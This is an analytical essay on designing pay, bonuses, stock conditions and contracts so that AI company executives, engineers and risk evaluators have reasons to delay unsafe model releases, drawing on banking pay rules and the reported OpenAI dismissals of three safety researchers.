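Some important evidence is hard to put into a formula, such as a red team's account of an attack that almost worked or an investigator's finding that a manager ignored a warning. A board can consider such evidence when it decides on bonuses, as Microsoft's board does for cybersecurity. In banking, the Financial Stability Board found that some companies give each of a chief executive's targets an explicit weight while others rely more on their pay committee's judgement. Where companies disclosed a formula, financial measures usually outweighed all the others combined.

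Relying on a board's judgement to cut pay fails when the board is unwilling to use it. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, had weaknesses in its risk management that were already known. But according to the Financial Stability Board, the bank's pay committee decided not to reduce variable pay because it feared losing more of its senior executives, who already earned less than their counterparts at similar banks. The directors of an AI company would have the same fear, because rivals offer researchers far larger sums.

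Directors may also depend on the people whose pay they set. Reuters reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board committee for nominations and governance. A partial remedy is a preset pay deduction that applies unless the board votes to waive it and publishes its reasons. Directors could still allow for unusual circumstances but could no longer avoid a difficult decision by doing nothing.

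### Ten percent of what?

To delay a release, a safety bonus has to outweigh whatever else someone would gain from releasing the model. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a salary of $700,000 and about $30.3 million in unvested stock units, according to Financial Express. Suppose an executive with the same pay could also earn a safety bonus of 10% of salary, and that releasing a model now, instead of testing it for three more months, would forfeit the whole bonus but raise the share price by 5% until the stock vests. The executive would lose $70,000 and gain about $1.5 million by releasing now.

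Releasing early would cost this executive a $70,000 bonus and add about $1.5 million to the value of their stock. A 0.23% rise in the share price would be enough to make up for the lost bonus. This example overstates how well the bonus deters a rushed release, because it assumes that rushing makes a safety failure certain, when it usually only makes one more likely.

A condition on the stock itself would have more effect. Suppose a fifth of the unvested units depend on a safety condition that the executive would certainly meet by waiting. Releasing early would then lose the executive money on average if it raised the chance of failing the condition above about 24%. The company wouldn't have to pay anything extra, though executives might ask for a larger award to offset the risk.

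No realistic condition on new awards can offset the stakes founders already own. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion, so a 5% rise in its value would add over $1 billion. For founders, who can stop a release matters more than how new awards are designed. A trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, but all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model.

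The founders have also shown restraint without a known safety bonus. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says their agreement with the trust helped delay the Mythos model's release by several months. He adds that they felt they were ahead of their rivals at the time, so a delay that risked losing the lead would be a harder test of their restraint.

### Different jobs, different terms

Executives decide when to release a model and how much to spend on safety, so conditions on their stock and long deferral of their pay suit them best. An engineer who makes models more capable has little influence over the company's yearly safety results, but can leave monitoring on during a training run and report strange behaviour. For engineers, a payer could combine deductions for individual breaches with a release gate that the whole team shares.

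Safety staff who build protections can reasonably earn a modest bonus when outside testers find the system harder to break. Staff who judge whether a model is safe enough to release are like auditors, and their pay should not depend on their conclusion. The Financial Stability Board similarly recommends that banks set the pay of risk and compliance staff independently of the business they check, and base it mainly on how well they do their own jobs. Banks follow this only in part. The Board found that profit still counted toward many chief risk officers' pay, though typically for less than half of the assessment.

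### Should risk evaluators own shares?

OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness, who would work on reducing harms from its models (Fortune, 2025). The equity gives whoever holds the job the same conflict of interest as an auditor who owns shares in the client. Paying risk evaluators only in cash would remove this conflict.

Anthropic applies this principle to its trustees but not to its board. Financial Express reports that outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock. That policy appears to cover the two directors on the safety and risk committee, who may have to decide whether a danger justifies delaying a product.

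A company with Anthropic's revenue could afford to pay its evaluators in cash instead of stock. At OpenAI's average of $1.5 million of stock per employee a year, replacing the stock of 100 evaluators would cost $150 million a year. Evaluators would be harder to keep if their colleagues' shares doubled in value and their own salaries did not. But raising their salaries whenever the share price rose would again give them a financial interest in the share price.

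It would be safer to pay evaluators in cash than in shares, and to give their findings a formal role, such as control of a gate. If an evaluator's shares would lose $2 million when the company agrees that a release is too dangerous, some evaluators will not give the warning at all. Some people argue that owning shares makes evaluators' warnings more convincing, because an evaluator who gives a warning despite that potential loss clearly means it. Colleagues may also be more willing to accept bad news from someone who shares their losses. Both points have some force in a company that decides by persuasion, but they only apply when the evaluator gives the warning.

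A company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Executives and research leaders judge risk too, and paying all of them in cash would be a much larger change. A practical rule would cover anyone who signs a risk assessment or can overrule one. People who move into such a job would have to sell the shares they already own, or the change in their pay would achieve little.

Equity can affect what people say even after they leave, because few would give up a large amount of money to speak freely. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity to be free to criticise the company.

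### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator can lose their job even with a perfect pay contract. On October 8, 2026, safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang published a letter about being fired by OpenAI the week before. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the company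 fired her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get it removed. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three also said they had coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a serious breach beyond what the letter describes and denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including keeping its promise to bring in outside assessors.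 Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November the company named METR as one of its four assessors.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But the managers whose decisions evaluators may criticise should not be the only judges of such a case. Suppose an evaluator would lose $4 million in unvested pay if dismissed, and thinks a blunt report would raise the chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points. Writing the report would cost the evaluator $200,000 on average, even if the company pays them a flat salary.

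A company could reduce that drawback by giving written reasons for any dismissal of a risk evaluator and requiring an independent committee to approve it. It could also hold the evaluator's unvested pay in a separate account until the committee decides. The company could still dismiss an evaluator for real misconduct.

### The case against a formula

Many AI staff already care about safety for its own sake. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, KJZZ reports, although many presumably own shares that could lose value as a result. A bonus might weaken this motive. An engineer who would have delayed a launch out of conscience may start to think of a $20,000 safety bonus as the price of going ahead. It is uncertain how often this would happen, but the risk is a good reason not to pay for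 acts that staff already consider a duty.

Formulas also give people a reason to hide bad news, and they can falsely reassure a board. Directors who see a safety bonus pay out every year may stop asking questions, much as Transocean celebrated its safety record in the year of a disaster. A small bonus could then be worse than none, because it would hardly affect staff but would make directors less careful.

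But a company that leaves safety out of its pay plan still pays for speed. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though the amounts are probably very unequal. Tallarita notes that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will put pressure on the company. So employees already have a large financial incentive that can conflict with their conscience. The objections are strong against paying for each point on a test that developers can game, but much weaker against a gate or against holding back pay until hidden failures have had time to appear.

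### Customers and insurers

Customers can use the same forms in their contracts. A hospital group that pays $2 million a year for a model could withhold 10% of the payment for a year and keep that money if the developer conceals a breach. It could also refuse each new version until an independent team has tested it. A small customer has little power to demand such terms, but a group of hospitals or a government could negotiate for many buyers at once.

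Besides basing its premium on test results, an insurer can make the developer pay the first part of any loss. It should be cautious about cancelling the whole policy when the developer fails a gate, because people harmed by a failure might then receive nothing from a developer that can't pay. Charging a higher premium, or making the developer bear a larger share of the loss, would preserve some of the incentive while keeping the insurance that compensates victims. Either arrangement affects the company's finances but not directly its employees' pay, so managers would still have to pass the incentive on to the people who do the work.
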